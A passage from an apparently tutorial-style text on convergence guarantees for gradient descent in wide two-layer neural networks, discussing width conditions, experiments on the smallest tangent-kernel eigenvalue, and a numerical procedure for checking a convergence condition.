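Finally, the loss function may differ. Li and colleagues list results for classification with the logistic loss in which two-layer ReLU networks need a width of only 1/γ⁸, up to logarithms, where γ is now the margin of the linearised features. This width does not depend explicitly on n, but for arbitrary labels the only general guarantee is a margin of about √(λ/n) at a = 1. Then 1/γ⁸ is n⁴/λ⁴, the same as Song and Yang's condition for any data.

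### Where fitting begins in experiments

Oymak and Soltanolkotabi tested how many neurons gradient descent needs. They drew 100 or 200 inputs at random from the unit sphere and gave them independent standard normal labels. They varied the width and the input dimension between 0 and 25 and initialized the weights as their theorems prescribe. The step size was 0.15 for softplus and 0.1 for the ReLU. They stopped each run after 15,000 steps, or earlier if the error fell below 0.0025 times the norm of the label vector, which they counted as a success. For each combination of width and dimension, they recorded the fraction of ten runs that succeeded.

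Training starts to succeed near the curve md = n. The boundary follows this curve more closely with 200 inputs than with 100, and Oymak and Soltanolkotabi suggest that md > (1 + ε)n may be enough for random data, for any small ε > 0. Their theorem for smooth activations requires md ≥ n², even ignoring constants, which is 10,000 hidden weights for 100 inputs and 40,000 for 200. The largest network in the grid has 625, so the theorem covers none of the successes.

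A proof explains the failures on one side of the curve. The n outputs are a piecewise smooth function of the md weights, so if md is less than n, the set of possible outputs has zero volume in n-dimensional space. With probability 1, the network therefore cannot exactly fit labels drawn from a continuous distribution. The tolerance of 0.0025 makes little difference, since a linear model with 99 weights and 100 random labels typically leaves a relative error of 10%, forty times the threshold.

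So md ≥ n is necessary for fitting typical labels, while every other width in the table is only sufficient. Du and colleagues cite a partial converse by Soudry and Carmon from 2016: if md ≥ n, the training error of a two-layer ReLU network is zero at every local minimum where the loss is differentiable. This does not prove convergence, because gradient descent might still end at a point where the loss is not differentiable. The experiments make it plausible that md slightly above n is enough for random inputs and random labels, but they used at most 200 samples, and Oymak and Soltanolkotabi warn that unfavourable data could need many more weights. Montanari and Zhong's simulation, in which the starting kernel became invertible at md = n, also used random data.

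### Measuring the smallest eigenvalue during training

Razborov's experiments from 2022 are larger and include the running example. He trained the hidden weights of ReLU networks on random inputs in 100 dimensions, with output weights ±1 and random labels of the same size as the initial outputs. He used widths of 100, 200, 500 and 1,000 and between 100 and 1,000 samples, with ten runs for each combination. He counted a run as a success when the loss had fallen by a factor of at least 10¹⁰, and stopped it as a failure if the error rose from one step to the next.

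All of these runs converged, though some of the wider networks needed smaller steps. At width 100 he raised the number of samples to 5,000, half the number of weights, and every run still converged. He compared the smallest eigenvalue of K at the end of training with its value at the start. The table gives averages, with the distance the weights moved shown as a fraction of their approximate starting length, √(md).

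| Width | Samples | Smallest eigenvalue, end ÷ start | Neuron-input pairs that ever flipped | Distance moved ÷ starting length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.91 | 8% | 0.22 |
| 500 | 1,000 | 0.84 | 11% | 0.32 |
| 200 | 1,000 | 0.76 | 17% | 0.53 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 0.73 | 23% | 0.79 |
| 100 | 3,000 | 0.56 | 34% | 1.9 |
| 100 | 5,000 | 0.36 | 42% | 3.6 |

The convergence proof keeps the smallest singular value above half its starting value, which means keeping the smallest eigenvalue above a quarter of its starting value. Even the last row, where the weights moved 3.6 times their starting length, meets this condition, although that row rests on a single run. The running example at width 100 converged after about 1,840 steps, and its smallest singular value fell by only 15%. These networks are far from lazy, yet their smallest singular values fell little. Razborov measured the eigenvalue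 systematically only at the start and end of training. In the few runs where he tracked it throughout, it never dipped and then recovered.

He also chose labels that put the initial error along the eigenvector with the smallest eigenvalue, which is the worst case for the guaranteed rate. The results at width 100 did not differ noticeably from those with random labels.

Training sometimes failed when the labels put the whole initial error on one input. With 1,000 samples and width 100, 19 of 20 runs converged. With 2,000 samples, all ten runs failed, even at a tenth of the step size, although the network had five times as many weights as samples.

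A short estimate suggests why. In the common normalisation, the error on the chosen input is √n ≈ 45. The ReLU never changes faster than its argument, so removing this error requires a root-mean-square change in w_j·x of at least √(n/m) ≈ 4.5 over the 100 neurons. At the start, w_j·x is a standard normal variable, so training has to change almost the entire activation pattern on that input. Having more weights than samples may therefore not be enough for every choice of labels. The failures are not conclusive either, because a rise in the error from one step to the next does not prove that training was stuck.

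In the two-layer experiment of Tsipory and colleagues, the smallest eigenvalue of the matrix built from the neurons' outputs also stayed away from zero when they trained without noise, and its size depended mainly on the data set they had drawn. *Spectral Evolution and Invariance in Linear-width Neural Networks* offers a partial explanation of this for networks with smooth activations.

This 2022 paper treats networks whose width, sample size and input dimension grow in proportion. It shows that after any fixed number of gradient steps, the eigenvalues of the tangent kernel have the same limiting distribution as at initialization, and the smallest eigenvalue keeps its initial lower bound. Because the number of steps stays fixed while the network grows, the result covers only the early phase of training.

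### Testing the condition on a concrete network

The condition 4Lr0 ≤ σ0² does not need random data or an infinitely wide network. Anyone with a particular network, data set and starting point can check it numerically:

1. Compute the slopes of all neurons on all inputs, form K = a²(XXᵀ) ⊙ (SSᵀ/m), and take the square root of its smallest eigenvalue to get σ0. For 1,000 samples K has a million entries at any width. Double precision is advisable, because single precision loses eigenvalues below about 10⁻⁷ of the largest.
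2. Run the network once on the training inputs and measure the length of the error vector, r0.
3. For a smooth activation, take the proved bound L ≤ aM‖X‖/√m. To see how loose it is, train the network and record ‖J_t − J_0‖/‖θ_t − θ_0‖ at a number of steps. The numerator is the square root of the largest eigenvalue of a²(XXᵀ) ⊙ (ΔΔᵀ/m), where Δ holds the changes in the slopes.
4. Compute the ratio L r0/σ0².

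Gradient flow reaches zero loss if the ratio is below 1/2. Gradient descent does too if the ratio is at most 1/16 and the step size is at most 1/(2β²), where β is an upper bound on ‖J‖. For stochastic gradient descent, a 90% guarantee requires a ratio of about 1/160.

For softplus in the running example, with a = 1 and the infinite-width value of σ0, the ratio is about 2,700/√m. It is 270 at 100 neurons, 27 at 10,000 and 0.27 at 100 million. The ratio is somewhat larger for a narrow network, because its σ0 is typically smaller.

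Passing the test guarantees convergence to zero loss only when the test uses a proved bound on L. An estimate along the path covers only the points that training visited, and L could be larger elsewhere in the ball. The estimate also comes too late to predict the outcome, since one already knows by then whether the loss reached zero. It is still useful for diagnosis. If the ratio stays large with the measured L, then σ0 and r0 are the cause, and a sharper bound on L would not make the proof work.

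For the ReLU, L is infinite, so step 3 has to compare ‖J_t − J_0‖ with σ0/2 directly. In Razborov's runs at width 100, 23 of the 100 neurons flipped at some point on an average input. Putting F = 23 into the flip bound a‖X‖√(F/m) gives about 2.0, while σ0/2 is at most about 0.18. The bound is therefore at least about 11 times too large for step 3, even though the network's smallest singular value fell by only 15%.

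Nguyen's theorem applies when both layers of a ReLU network train, and its condition does not involve L or flips. The condition depends on the smallest singular value of Φ, the norms of the weight matrices and r0, all at initialization, and on positive constants C_1 and C_2 that set how far each layer may move. With standard Gaussian hidden weights, output weights of variance 1/m, labels ±1 and λ̃ ≈ 0.036, the running example satisfies the condition at about 3 × 10¹¹ neurons when C_1 = C_2 = 1. Raising C_2 to 29, which lets the output weights move further, lowers this to about 4 × 10⁸.

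If the test fails, the proof does not apply, but training may still succeed. The proof covers the worst case, in which the entire change in the Jacobian J lowers its smallest singular value. Redrawing all the weights at random would change J by far more than σ0/2, yet its smallest singular value would typically stay about the same. Training that moves the weights far may also change J without lowering its smallest singular value much.

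The exception is when md < n, which makes σ0 zero and leaves typical labels with no exact fit. If σ0 is zero although md ≥ n, the first things to look for are duplicate inputs and, for the ReLU, inputs on which no neuron is active. Duplicates with different labels rule out zero loss at any width. An input without active neurons gives a zero row in J, so its error doesn't affect the weights until updates from other inputs activate a neuron for it.
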